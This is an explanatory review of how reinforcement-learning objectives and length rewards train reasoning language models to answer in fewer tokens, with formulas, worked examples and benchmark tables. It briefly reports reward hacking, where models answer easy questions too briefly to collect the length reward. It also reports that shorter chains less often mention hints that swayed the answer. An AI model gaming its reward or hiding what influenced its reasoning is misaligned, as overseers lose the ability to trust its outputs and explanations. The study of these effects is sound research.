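# Optimisation objective versus reward design in training language models to reason efficiently

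## What is being compared when a model is trained to reason in fewer tokens?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate working, its chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. The practice began with prompting. Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that models do better on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems if the user asks for the steps. According to *Exstill* (2026), by the end of 2024 OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train its o1 models to produce long chains without being asked, trying several strategies and correcting errors. Both accuracy and response length increased. Research on efficient reasoning tries to shorten the responses without reducing accuracy.

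Developers can train a model to reason in fewer tokens by changing the reward, so that a short correct answer scores higher than a long one, or by changing the objective, which determines how rewards are used to adjust the model's weights. Most published methods change the reward, but several papers from late 2025 and 2026 argue that the objective matters more.

### What long chains cost

Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output. Providers let users choose how much a model reasons, with low effort for speed and high effort for hard problems. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that, across benchmark runs with reasoning switched on, reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of generated tokens.

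A longer chain of thought also takes more time, because a model generates its tokens one after another. Techniques such as speculative decoding speed up generation, but the model still has to produce the whole chain. *Memory Augmentation Unlocks Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives this as a reason to shorten the chain itself. A longer chain also uses more memory, because the model stores intermediate results for every token so far in the key-value cache. *LightThinker++* (2026) reports that for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, this cache takes up about as much room as the model itself once the text reaches 10,000 tokens.

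Some of this length is unnecessary. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) surveys this problem, usually called overthinking, in which models produce long, redundant chains of reasoning even for trivial questions. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example. The question asks for total sales over two months, with 48 in the first and half as many in the second. The model gets 72, double-checks and gets 72 again, multiplies 48 by 1.5 and gets 72 a third time, and then recaps the steps before answering.

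Developers have already cut token use substantially. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* compares two OpenAI models at roughly 27% accuracy on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens, and in December 2025, GPT-5.2 on low effort needed about 5 million. The comparison doesn't separate gains in capability from gains in concision, so it can't show which training method saved the tokens. Showing that requires experiments that start from the same model.

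### One training step

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score the model's answers. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can do this. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes a set-up in which the model puts its final answer in a marked box and a rule compares it with the known solution, or a compiler runs the model's code against test cases. Researchers call these scores verifiable rewards, to distinguish them from scores given by a second neural network trained to imitate human judgement. DeepSeek's first model of this kind, R1-Zero, received one reward for correctness and another for keeping its reasoning inside designated tags, but length did not affect its reward. During training, its score on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer.

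A correctness reward does not discourage that growth in response length. A correct answer gets the same reward whether it takes 50 tokens or 2,000 (*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, 2026).

The algorithm DeepSeek used, and the one that most work on efficient reasoning starts from, is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. In this setting "policy" means the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a question. A single training step goes like this:

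1. Take a question and sample a group of $G$ complete responses, or rollouts, from the current policy. DeepSeek sampled 16 per question for R1-Zero, with 32 questions in each step.
2. Give each rollout $i$ a reward $R_i$.
3. Turn each reward into an advantage $\hat{A}_i$, a measure of how much better or worse the rollout did than its group.
4. Adjust the weights so that the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those of rollouts with a negative advantage become less so.

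The advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If two of four rollouts are right and two are wrong, with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. (This uses the population formula for the standard deviation. Some software uses the sample formula, which divides by $G-1$. That is why Zhao and colleagues get ±0.7071 instead of ±1 for a group of two with rewards 1 and 0.) If all four rollouts are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with others to the same question, which is why GRPO usually needs many samples per question. But GRPO doesn't need the extra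 network that the older algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains to predict rewards, which is typically about as large as the policy.

For the update, each token $t$ of rollout $i$ contributes a term:

$$L_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}$$

The objective averages these terms over the tokens of each rollout and then over the rollouts in the group, and training adjusts the weights to maximise the result across questions:

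$$J = \sum_{i} \frac{1}{G\,n_i} \sum_{t} L_{i,t}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the current policy gives token $t$ divided by the probability the policy gave it when generating the rollout. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so an unnecessary step in a correct answer is reinforced as strongly as the step that solved the problem.

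The clip function limits how far one batch of rollouts can change a token's probability. Once the ratio passes $1+\varepsilon$ on a token with a positive advantage, or falls below $1-\varepsilon$ on a token with a negative one, that token stops contributing to the update. Researchers choose different limits. *JustRL* (He, Qu et al., 2025) sets them at 0.8 and 1.28, while DeepSeek used an $\varepsilon$ of 10 in one stage of training R1 and warned that a low value hurts performance and a high one risks instability. Clipping only takes effect when the trainer makes several updates from the same rollouts, since every ratio is 1 at the first update.

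The term $D_{i,t}$ estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has drifted from a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalised. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04, *DeepSeek-R1* set it to 0.001, and He and colleagues left the term out.

Trainers closely watch entropy, although it does not appear in the formula. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If it collapses, the rollouts in a group come out nearly alike and their rewards match, leaving little to compare.

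### Reward and objective

The reward is the number a response gets, and the objective turns those numbers into an update. This working distinction is easy to apply to the group of four above.

Suppose the two correct rollouts have 1,500 and 6,000 tokens, and the trainer gives a reward of 1 to responses that are correct and within 4,000 tokens, and 0 to all others. This truncation reward is the crudest length penalty, and it is a reward-level intervention. It changes the rewards from 1, 1, 0, 0 to 1, 0, 0, 0, and the advantages become about +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58. The long correct answer's advantage falls from +1 to −0.58, the same as that of the two wrong answers.

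With the rewards still at 1, 0, 0, 0, removing the division by the standard deviation changes the advantages to +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25. The model receives a different update even though each response has the same reward as before. This is an objective-level intervention, as is any change to the clipping limits, the KL term or the division by $n_i$.

*DeepSeekMath* makes a similar split but adds a third part. It describes training methods by their data source, their reward function and the algorithm that converts data and rewards into a weight on each token's gradient. The data source determines which questions and responses the model learns from, and is part of neither the reward nor the objective. Several of the methods in this dispute change the data source.

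### The claim

In February 2026, Zhao and colleagues wrote that recent evidence suggests principled design of the optimisation objective "plays a more critical role than sophisticated reward design". In support, they cite JustRL and a 2025 paper from the chip company NVIDIA, *DLER*, by Liu, Dong and colleagues.

Neither work makes quite that claim. Liu and colleagues credit "the choice of RL optimization algorithm", and they also speak of a training recipe with four parts: normalising advantages over the whole batch, raising the upper clipping limit, filtering out questions whose rollouts all earned the same reward, and using the truncation reward. Only the normalisation and the clipping change the objective in the sense above. The filter changes the data, and truncation is a reward.

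JustRL uses "recipe" even more broadly, to cover a single training stage, fixed settings, an untuned prompt and a cap on context length. It aimed for accuracy, and shorter responses were a by-product. It also kept GRPO's standard advantage and a plain right-or-wrong reward. Its results bear on whether training needs elaborate additions, which is a different question from whether the objective matters more than the reward.

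"Objective", "optimisation algorithm" and "recipe" are progressively broader terms, so evidence for a recipe need not support a claim about the objective. The word "sophisticated" also matters, because Zhao and colleagues and the DLER team both keep a length reward, truncation, and neither claims that rewards are unimportant. The defensible claim is that, once a model has some crude incentive to be brief, fixing how training uses the reward helps more than refining the reward itself.

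Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) argue instead, in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, that the effectiveness of reinforcement learning for reasoning is "fundamentally governed by reward design". Their survey covers rewards for reasoning in general, and brevity is only a small part of it. They also warn that the choice of algorithm, the data and the sampling procedure all confound the measured effect of a reward. Similarly, the reward can confound the measured effect of an objective. Researchers can credit the objective for a difference only if they hold the reward, the data and the starting model fixed, which a comparison between two complete training recipes does not do.

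### Reading the scores

Each experiment measures at least a model's accuracy and the average number of tokens in its responses. The accuracy–length frontier is the best accuracy that any of the compared methods reaches at each length. A method falls behind the frontier if another method produces shorter responses and higher accuracy. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, for example, TokenSkip, which trains on reasoning chains with the less important tokens deleted, had 55.6% accuracy with an average of 12,838 tokens, while the original model had 73.3% with 8,199.

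Many papers also report Pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of $N$ sampled responses is correct. It helps show whether training has narrowed the range of solutions a model can find, which average accuracy can hide. Zhao and colleagues sample 64 responses per problem on the competition sets and 16 on the others.

Zhao and colleagues combine accuracy and length into one figure by dividing accuracy by tokens, which amounts to accuracy points per hundred tokens. Their averages over five mathematics benchmarks show that this ratio can favour short answers too heavily. Of the two trained models below, LASER was trained with a bonus for correct answers under a target length, and L1 was trained to keep to a length limit stated in the prompt. The last column, calculated from Zhao and colleagues' figures, squares the accuracy before dividing by tokens, a variant that Zhu and Li describe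 as a guard against rewarding brevity alone.

| 7B model | Accuracy (%) | Pass@N (%) | Average tokens | Points per 100 tokens | Accuracy² ÷ tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.3 | 84.6 | 8,199 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| LASER | 72.8 | 84.2 | 3,660 | 1.99 | 1.45 |
| L1 | 67.3 | 82.5 | 2,356 | 2.86 | 1.92 |

L1 has by far the highest ratio of accuracy to tokens, but it loses six points of accuracy, and on AIME 2024 alone it drops from 54.0% to 39.3%. On this ratio, a model that guessed in ten tokens and was right 5% of the time would score 50 points per hundred tokens and beat everything in the table. Squaring accuracy narrows L1's lead over LASER but doesn't remove it. None of these three models is more accurate than another while also using fewer tokens, so the frontier doesn't rank them, and the choice depends on how much accuracy the user would trade for a saved token. L1's Pass@N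 fell by only about two points, which suggests that it can still find most of the solutions, but less reliably.

Failed attempts dominate average length. Liu and colleagues counted an average of 245 reasoning steps in the original 7B model's correct responses to AIME 2024 and 736 in its incorrect ones. A method can therefore shorten the average a great deal by making the model stop sooner on problems it would have got wrong anyway.

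Most of the experiments use the 1.5 and 7 billion parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, which Zhu and Li list among the most widely adopted models in the field. DeepSeek released them in January 2025. It made them by distillation, training small existing Qwen models to imitate the outputs of its large model R1. They are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are useful for comparing training methods but do not show what AI can do now. They are also very wordy before any efficiency training. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the 1.5B model uses an average of 2,533 tokens per problem on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. Such a model starts with many tokens it can do without, so a method that cuts its token use by 70 or 80% would presumably achieve a smaller reduction on a model that was terse from the start.

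Even the baseline score differs between papers. The unmodified 1.5B model scores 25.3% on AIME 2024 in Zhao and colleagues' tests, 29.8% in Liu and colleagues' and 29.9% in He and colleagues'. He and colleagues sampled at a slightly different temperature and added a second checker to catch correct answers that the rule-based one had missed. The other two teams report the same sampling settings, yet their scores differ by more than four points. Many of the disputed gains are smaller than that, so they are meaningful only when one team has tested both models in the same way.

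## How do length rewards work?

Most published length rewards fit one formula, which Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, set out when they introduced LASER:

$$R = C + \lambda S$$

$C$ is the accuracy reward, here 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. $S$ is the length reward, which depends on the response's token count $n$. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much length matters, and a designer can set it to zero for some responses, usually the wrong ones. (Liu, Zhou and colleagues use $\lambda$ only as this switch and put the strength, $\alpha$, inside $S$. The total is the same either way.)

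The designs differ mainly in whether they compare $n$ with a fixed limit, the lengths of the other responses in the group, a number in the prompt, or the length the original model would have needed.

### The main designs

The truncation reward uses a fixed limit. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, apply it by cutting each rollout off at $\tau$ tokens before grading it:

$$R = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if correct and } n \le \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

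In the general formula, a correct response over the limit has $\lambda S = -1$, which cancels the entire reward for the correct answer. Hou and colleagues liked this reward because it has no coefficient to tune. They also state the limit in the prompt. Since a limit far below the model's usual length can seriously reduce accuracy, they lower it in rounds, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. They describe their method as leaving the reward function unchanged, presumably because the grader is the same and only receives less text.

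Liu, Zhou and colleagues thought truncation too harsh on long but sound reasoning. LASER lets the model finish, within a window of 16,384 tokens, and pays a bonus for correct answers that meet a much lower target:

$$R = C + \alpha\, C\,\mathbb{1}[n \le \tau]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. DAPO, a 2025 training recipe, softens the limit in another way. According to *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), its penalty starts at a threshold below the hard limit and grows gradually until the response reaches that limit.

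Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, set no limit at all. They compare each correct response with the other correct responses to the same question:

$$R = C\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{n-\mu}{s}\right)\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the correct responses' lengths, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Measuring length relative to the question's correct responses avoids penalising hard problems, where every correct solution is long, more than easy ones. The sigmoid, together with an $\alpha$ below 1, guarantees that even a very long correct answer earns more than a wrong one.

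Arora and Zanette also prove that, in a simplified setting, maximising this reward does not reduce accuracy. They assume that the model can assign any probabilities to a finite list of responses, with at least one correct response for each question. The policy that maximises the reward then always gives the shortest correct response. But the proof covers only the optimum, and their own training ran for only 100 steps, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a real model loses during training.

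*Kimi k1.5* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compares each response with the shortest and longest in its group:

$$S = 0.5 - \frac{n - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}}$$

Correct responses receive $S$. Wrong ones receive $S$ only if $S$ is negative, so a short wrong answer gets no bonus but a long one gets a penalty. The Kimi team introduced this reward because response length rose sharply during reinforcement learning. They found that the penalty could slow early training, so they first trained without it and then applied it at a constant strength.

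L1 (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) takes its target length from the prompt, so users can choose it. Its exact version applies $S = -|n - \tau|$ to both right and wrong answers, which penalises responses equally for being too short or too long by the same amount. A second version, L1-Max, penalises only responses that exceed the budget.

O1-Pruner, by Luo and colleagues (2025), bases its length reward on the ratio of a reference model's average length on a question to the new response's length. The reference model is normally the model before efficiency training. Because the reward uses a ratio, halving a 10,000-token solution earns as much as halving a 1,000-token one. A second term compares accuracy with the reference model's. Arora and Zanette ran O1-Pruner as a baseline and gave this term a weight of 2, as Luo and colleagues suggest. Unlike the other designs here, O1-Pruner trains offline,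 on responses collected in advance.

### One group, scored seven ways

Suppose a model produces three correct responses, of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, and a wrong one of 8,000. The target is 5,000 tokens and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the value that *The Art of Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used to compare several of these rewards. L1 applies its penalty per token, so its row uses 0.0003 instead, the value Liu, Zhou and colleagues give for it.

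| Reward | 2,000, correct | 4,000, correct | 6,000, correct | 8,000, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Truncation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| LASER | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 | 0 |
| LASER-DE | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Arora and Zanette | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0 |
| *Kimi k1.5* | 1.20 | 1.07 | 0.93 | −0.20 |
| L1, exact version | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.90 |

Truncation at 5,000 tokens trains the model to finish within that limit, but a correct answer gets the same reward at 2,000 tokens as at 4,000, and a solution that takes 6,000 gets no credit. LASER also rewards correct answers equally at any length below its target, but above the target a correct answer still gets one point more than a wrong one.

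Arora and Zanette's reward and Kimi's always give the shorter of two correct responses a higher reward, however short both already are. Both measure length relative to the group, so dividing every length in the table by ten would leave their two rows unchanged. The same change would remove the incentive for brevity under truncation and LASER, because every response would then be under the target. With a relative penalty, the only limit on shortening is the accuracy the model loses when it cuts too much.

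The last column matters most on questions the model can't solve. If all four responses were wrong, Kimi's rewards would be 0, 0, −0.07 and −0.20, and the model would learn only to make its wrong answers shorter. Under truncation, LASER, and Arora and Zanette's reward, all four responses would get zero and the model would learn nothing. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* credits a method called Short-RL with showing that penalising length only in correct answers can make training more stable, and says the reason remained an open question.

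LASER-DE goes the other way and pays wrong responses for exceeding the target, on the theory that a model which hasn't found the answer should keep looking. (Wu and colleagues print this formula under the name LASER-D, which in the original paper is a different variant.)

In L1's row, the shortest correct response scores the lowest of the three. The exact version of L1 trains a model to match a requested length, so the model produces short answers only if someone asks for them.

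Some designs multiply the accuracy reward instead of adding to it, so when wrong answers are worth 0, only the rewards for correct answers change. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* rescales the reward by length, whereas other methods subtract a fixed penalty. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a production model with a reward for correct responses that shrinks as they use more words such as "wait" and "hmm". The developers apply this penalty to answers in the model's ordinary mode and exempt its thinking mode on mathematics and reasoning tasks. Near the end of training, the average mathematics rollout had 0.6 such words with the penalty and 7.3 without it.

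### What the designs achieved

Hou and colleagues tested on the mathematics problems in AIME 2024, the easier MATH500 and AMC 2023, and OlympiadBench. After three rounds of truncation, the 1.5B DeepSeek model's average length fell from 10,355 tokens to 3,574, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 56.8% to 57.4%. Going straight to the 2,000-token limit gave 56.9% accuracy and an average length of 4,650 tokens, so the gradual schedule helped. The model could write up to 32,768 tokens during testing, and averaged 5,631 on AIME.

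The gain in accuracy is probably partly due to the starting model, which had never been trained with reinforcement learning. Two models that had already had such training lost accuracy. DeepScaleR-1.5B fell from 65.7% to 63.2% with responses 43% shorter, and QwQ-32B fell from 85.6% to 82.4% with responses 49% shorter.

Arora and Zanette's penalty cut the 7B model's tokens by 16% on AIME 2024, 37% on MATH500 and 65% on GSM8K, while accuracy fell by 3.3, 2.2 and 1.7 points. Users can choose a different trade-off by changing $\alpha$. Setting it to 0.2 cut tokens by 27% on AIME and 83% on GSM8K, and the model backtracked about 6 times per MATH500 problem instead of 19.

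The shorter chains also more often left out what had influenced the model's answer. Arora and Zanette added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer D. When the hint changed the answer, the original model mentioned it 62% of the time. The models trained with a length penalty mentioned it 48% to 58% of the time, still well above the 30% for a model without reasoning training.

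Kimi's short model scored 60.8% on AIME 2024 using an average of 3,272 tokens, while the full long-reasoning model scored 77.5%. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the length reward, because the team also sharply reduced the maximum rollout length in the same phase.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained the 1.5B model with several of these rewards in the same set-up, which makes their comparisons more useful. LASER with a 2,048-token target reached 57.1% accuracy with 2,895 tokens, while truncation at 8,192 tokens reached 55.3% with 2,915. L1-Max with a 4,096-token setting averaged only 1,245 tokens, but its accuracy was lower, at 51.4%. L1-Max did best when the testers forced all the models to stop after very few tokens, a condition close to what L1 trains for.

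Liu, Zhou and colleagues' truncation results differ greatly from Hou and colleagues', although both teams used the same reward, starting model and test sets. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens and no gradual schedule, Hou and colleagues got 58.2% accuracy with 5,232 tokens, while Liu, Zhou and colleagues got 49.4% with 1,646. The two teams used different training questions and numbers of rollouts. Hou and colleagues also put the limit in the prompt and kept the shortest version of the model whose accuracy on earlier AIME exams had fallen by no more than a tenth. Nobody has isolated which of these differences matters, but together they changed accuracy by almost nine points under the same reward. That is more than the gap between any two length rewards that Liu, Zhou and colleagues compared at similar lengths.

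### Why penalties came to depend on difficulty

The usual argument for more elaborate rewards is that a uniform limit hurts hard questions, because a limit that trims waste from an easy solution can cut off a hard one before it reaches the answer. When Liu, Zhou and colleagues truncated responses at 8,192 tokens, accuracy fell by 4.1 points on AIME and 2.1 on MATH500. At 4,096 tokens, it fell by 9.7 and 6.2 points. They point out that over 75% of the original model's AIME responses were longer than 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH500.

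LASER-D therefore gives easy, medium and hard questions separate targets. It sorts questions by how many of their rollouts are correct, and every 20 steps or so it resets the targets using a sample of about 500 training questions. The target for each class is the shortest length at which the model can expect at least one complete, correct response:

$$P(n) \times k \ge 1$$

$P(n)$ is the share of responses that fit within $n$ tokens, and $k$ is the minimum number of correct responses that puts a question in that class. With eight rollouts, $k$ is 6 for easy questions, 3 for medium and 1 for hard. The target length therefore has to fit only a sixth of the responses for easy questions, but all of them for hard questions. In training, the target for hard questions stayed close to the 16,384-token maximum, so LASER-D puts almost no length pressure on them.

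With the same starting target of 4,096, LASER-D reached 60.3% using 3,520 tokens, while plain LASER reached 58.7% using 3,636. On AIME, LASER-D scored 34.2%, LASER 31.0% and the original model 28.9%. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the gap between the two methods is about one question.

Other designs keep a single length term and vary its coefficient. *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) introduces the Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), which estimates a question's difficulty from the share of rollouts that solve it. A question that the model solves three times out of four gets a stronger penalty than one it solves once out of four. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares ALP with other methods. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) has the same aim as ALP and trains on 3,200 GSM8K problems.

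The penalty coefficient can also change with the model's accuracy during training. Zhu and Li describe a method by Su and Cardie that does this, and note that Short-RL turns the penalty off when accuracy across a batch drops. Later work applies the penalty to individual reasoning steps rather than whole responses.

The case for adapting a length reward to difficulty is strongest when the reward uses a fixed limit. Arora and Zanette's penalty has the same $\alpha$ for every question, yet it saves far more tokens on easy problems than on hard ones. When Liu, Zhou and colleagues retrained the 1.5B model with that penalty, accuracy suffered more on the easier test set. Across four values of $\alpha$, accuracy fell by 5.8 to 9.5 points on MATH500, while on AIME it ranged from 3.9 points below the original to 1.3 above. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which the model earns the length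 reward by answering simple questions too briefly.

The coefficient also had surprisingly little effect in those runs. Raising $\alpha$ eightfold, from 0.05 to 0.4, reduced the average length only from 2,798 tokens to 2,629. In Arora and Zanette's experiments, a larger $\alpha$ generally gave shorter responses, but they didn't use GRPO's step of dividing advantages by the standard deviation, which can cancel the coefficient.

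## How can the training objective spoil a sensible length reward?

A length reward affects a model only through the training update. The update may compare each reward with the others in its group, rescale the result and spread it over the response's tokens. Each of these steps can distort a reward that looks reasonable.

### Long correct answers that count as wrong

Suppose four rollouts are all correct, and a length penalty gives them rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 because the last is much longer than the others. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation about 0.17, and normalising by these gives the long answer an advantage of −1.73. A wrong answer in a group with rewards 1, 1, 1, 0 has the same advantage, so the update pushes the long answer down as strongly as a wrong one, even though the designer gave it a reward of 0.5 for being correct.

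Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DRPO*, identify this as the root cause of the accuracy that models lose under length penalties. Their example has three correct rollouts, of 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens, and three wrong ones. Arora and Zanette's formula gives the correct ones rewards of 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20, and the wrong ones 0. The 4,000-token answer falls below the group's mean of 0.255, so its advantage drops from 1 to −0.17 and training makes it less likely even though it is correct.

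The example depends on a strong penalty. Its rewards correspond to $\alpha = 1$. With $\alpha$ at 0.4, the same answer would earn 0.68 and keep an advantage of about +0.69. More generally, let $p$ be the share of the group that is correct, and let a correct response earn $1 - \alpha s_i$, where $s_i$ is a length penalty between 0 and 1 that averages $\bar{s}$ over the correct responses. Its advantage is negative when

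$$\alpha\,(s_i - p\,\bar{s}) > 1 - p$$

The right-hand side is large when few rollouts are correct. At $\alpha = 0.4$, even a very long correct answer keeps a positive advantage until about three quarters of the group is correct. A mild penalty therefore makes the advantage of long correct answers negative mainly on questions the model already solves, where pressure to be brief should do the least harm.

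Other designs reverse it more strongly. Li and colleagues calculated the advantages that six published rewards produce for a group of ten rollouts. Eight are correct and range from 1,200 to 6,400 tokens, and two are wrong and have 1,200 and 1,300 tokens. The six rewards include HAPO, which compares a response with the shortest correct one so far for that question, and ShorterBetter, which rewards closeness to the shortest correct response in the group.

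| Reward | Advantage of the 6,400-token correct answer | Advantages of the two wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette | −0.02 | −0.72, −0.72 |
| HAPO | −0.10 | −1.57, −1.12 |
| LASER-D | −0.25 | −1.94, −1.94 |
| ALP | −0.32 | −1.92, −1.90 |
| L1-Max | −1.48 | −1.48, −1.48 |
| ShorterBetter | −2.53 | −0.35, −0.28 |

The first row's numbers are smaller because Arora and Zanette don't divide by the standard deviation. L1-Max treats the long correct answer like a wrong one, and ShorterBetter treats it as much worse. Under HAPO, six of the eight correct answers have a negative advantage.

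A negative advantage for a long correct answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because a length penalty exists to make such answers rarer. When every rollout is correct, GRPO's advantages still sum to zero, so some have to be negative. A stronger objection applies to L1-Max and ShorterBetter, where the update doesn't distinguish a wordy correct answer from a wrong one.

DRPO, short for Decoupled Reward Policy Optimization, avoids the problem by never comparing correct responses with wrong ones. It gives each response $o$ a score $s_\theta(o)$, the average log-probability of its tokens, and maximises

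$$\underset{\text{correct}}{\text{mean}}\big[\omega(o)\,s_\theta(o)\big] - \tau \log \underset{\text{wrong}}{\text{mean}}\big[e^{s_\theta(o)/\tau}\big]$$

The first term makes correct responses more probable. The second makes wrong ones less probable, with most of the pressure on those the model currently finds likeliest, and $\tau$ controls how concentrated that pressure is. A limit on the KL divergence from the previous policy takes the place of clipping. Length enters only through the weight on correct responses:

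$$\omega(o) = \frac{e^{r(o)/\eta}}{\text{mean}_{\text{correct}}\,e^{r/\eta}}, \qquad r(o) = 1 - \frac{n}{C}$$

Here $C$ is the maximum response length, and a smaller $\eta$ favours short answers more strongly. Li and colleagues derive the weight by finding the distribution over correct responses that maximises the average length reward while staying close to what the policy already produces. The solution has this closed form, so the trainer can reweight its existing rollouts without new data.

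For the three correct answers in the example, with $C$ at 8,000 tokens and $\eta$ at 0.1, the weights are 1.86, 0.99 and 0.15. The objective does not directly lower the probability of the 4,000-token answer, but that answer can still become rarer because probabilities sum to one and the shorter answers gain more.

On the 7B DeepSeek model, DRPO cut the average length from 3,053 tokens to 1,502 with a 2.6% loss of accuracy, measured against the same objective without a length reward. Arora and Zanette's method cut it from 2,975 to 1,841 with a 7.1% loss. On GSM8K, DRPO cut the 1.5B model's responses from 1,563 tokens to 356 with a 1.1% loss. Li and colleagues also tried a concave curve and a cosine for $r$. Both tended to give higher accuracy and longer responses than the straight line, so the choice of reward still mattered after they had fixed the objective.

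These tests stopped every response at 8,000 tokens, which favours any method that finishes early. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* allowed 16,000 tokens in training and 32,000 in testing. It trained the 1.5B model with DRPO, ALP and Arora and Zanette's penalty at several strengths, and found that length and accuracy behaved similarly under all three. This is evidence against the sign reversal being the root cause of lost accuracy, though it doesn't refute the arithmetic of the reversal.

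Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, give a similar diagnosis and a simpler repair. Suppose each correct response loses $\gamma$ per token and wrong ones earn 0. Before any division by the standard deviation, a correct response of $n_i$ tokens has the advantage

$$A_i = (1 - p) - \gamma\,(n_i - p\,\bar{L})$$

where $\bar{L}$ is the average length of the correct responses. If half the group is wrong, the formula compares the response with half the length of a typical correct answer. Peng and colleagues call this dilution of the length baseline and argue that it punishes correct answers too heavily.

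The method calculates a correctness advantage across the whole group and a length advantage among the correct responses only, which is zero for wrong responses. The trainer multiplies the length advantage by $p$, so that there is less pressure to shorten responses to hard questions, and subtracts the result from the correctness advantage.

In this formula, however, the difference in advantage between two correct responses is $-\gamma(n_i - n_j)$, whatever the value of $p$. Wrong answers therefore reduce every correct answer's advantage by the same amount, without strengthening the preference for short solutions over long ones.

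The ablation on the 1.5B model fits this reading:

| Version | MATH500 accuracy (%) | MATH500 tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy (%) | AIME 2025 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.0 | 4,662 | 21.9 | 12,158 |
| Full method | 86.2 | 3,248 | 26.5 | 9,616 |
| Length compared across the whole group | 86.5 | 3,973 | 25.4 | 11,111 |
| No weighting by $p$ | 86.3 | 3,044 | 21.9 | 8,992 |

The version that compares length across the whole group produced longer answers than the full method, at almost the same accuracy. If dilution made the penalty too harsh, that version should have produced the shortest answers. Separating the comparison mainly saved tokens. The larger accuracy gain, 4.6 points on the 30 questions of AIME 2025, came from weighting the penalty by $p$, and ALP already does much the same inside the reward.

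### Small differences with full-sized advantages

Rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.99 give the last rollout an advantage of −1.73, just as rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0 do. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so a difference of 0.01 counts as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

A designer who sets a small coefficient to keep a length penalty gentle may therefore get no gentleness at all. When every rollout in a group is correct, Arora and Zanette's reward is $1 - \alpha s_i$, and GRPO turns it into

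$$\hat{A}_i = -\frac{\alpha s_i - \alpha\bar{s}}{\alpha\,\text{std}(s)} = -\frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\text{std}(s)}$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ cancels in groups where every answer is correct, though it still matters in groups that contain a wrong answer. On easy questions, the pressure to be short therefore has full strength at any $\alpha$ above zero. This may be why raising $\alpha$ eightfold had so little effect when Liu, Zhou and colleagues retrained the 1.5B model with this reward.

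*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that dividing by the standard deviation distorts plain correctness rewards too. The standard deviation is 0.24 if 15 of 16 rollouts are correct and 0.5 if 8 are, so dividing by it roughly doubles the relative weight of the nearly solved question. The paper's variant of GRPO, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

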